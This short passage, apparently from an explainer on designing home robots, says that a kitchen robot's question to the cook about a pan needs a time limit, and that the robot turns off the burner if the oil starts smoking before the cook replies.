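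A question to the cook should have a time limit for the same reason. The robot can ask, "Are you still using this pan?" and keep watching while it waits. If the cook hasn't replied by the time the oil starts to smoke, the robot should turn off the burner.
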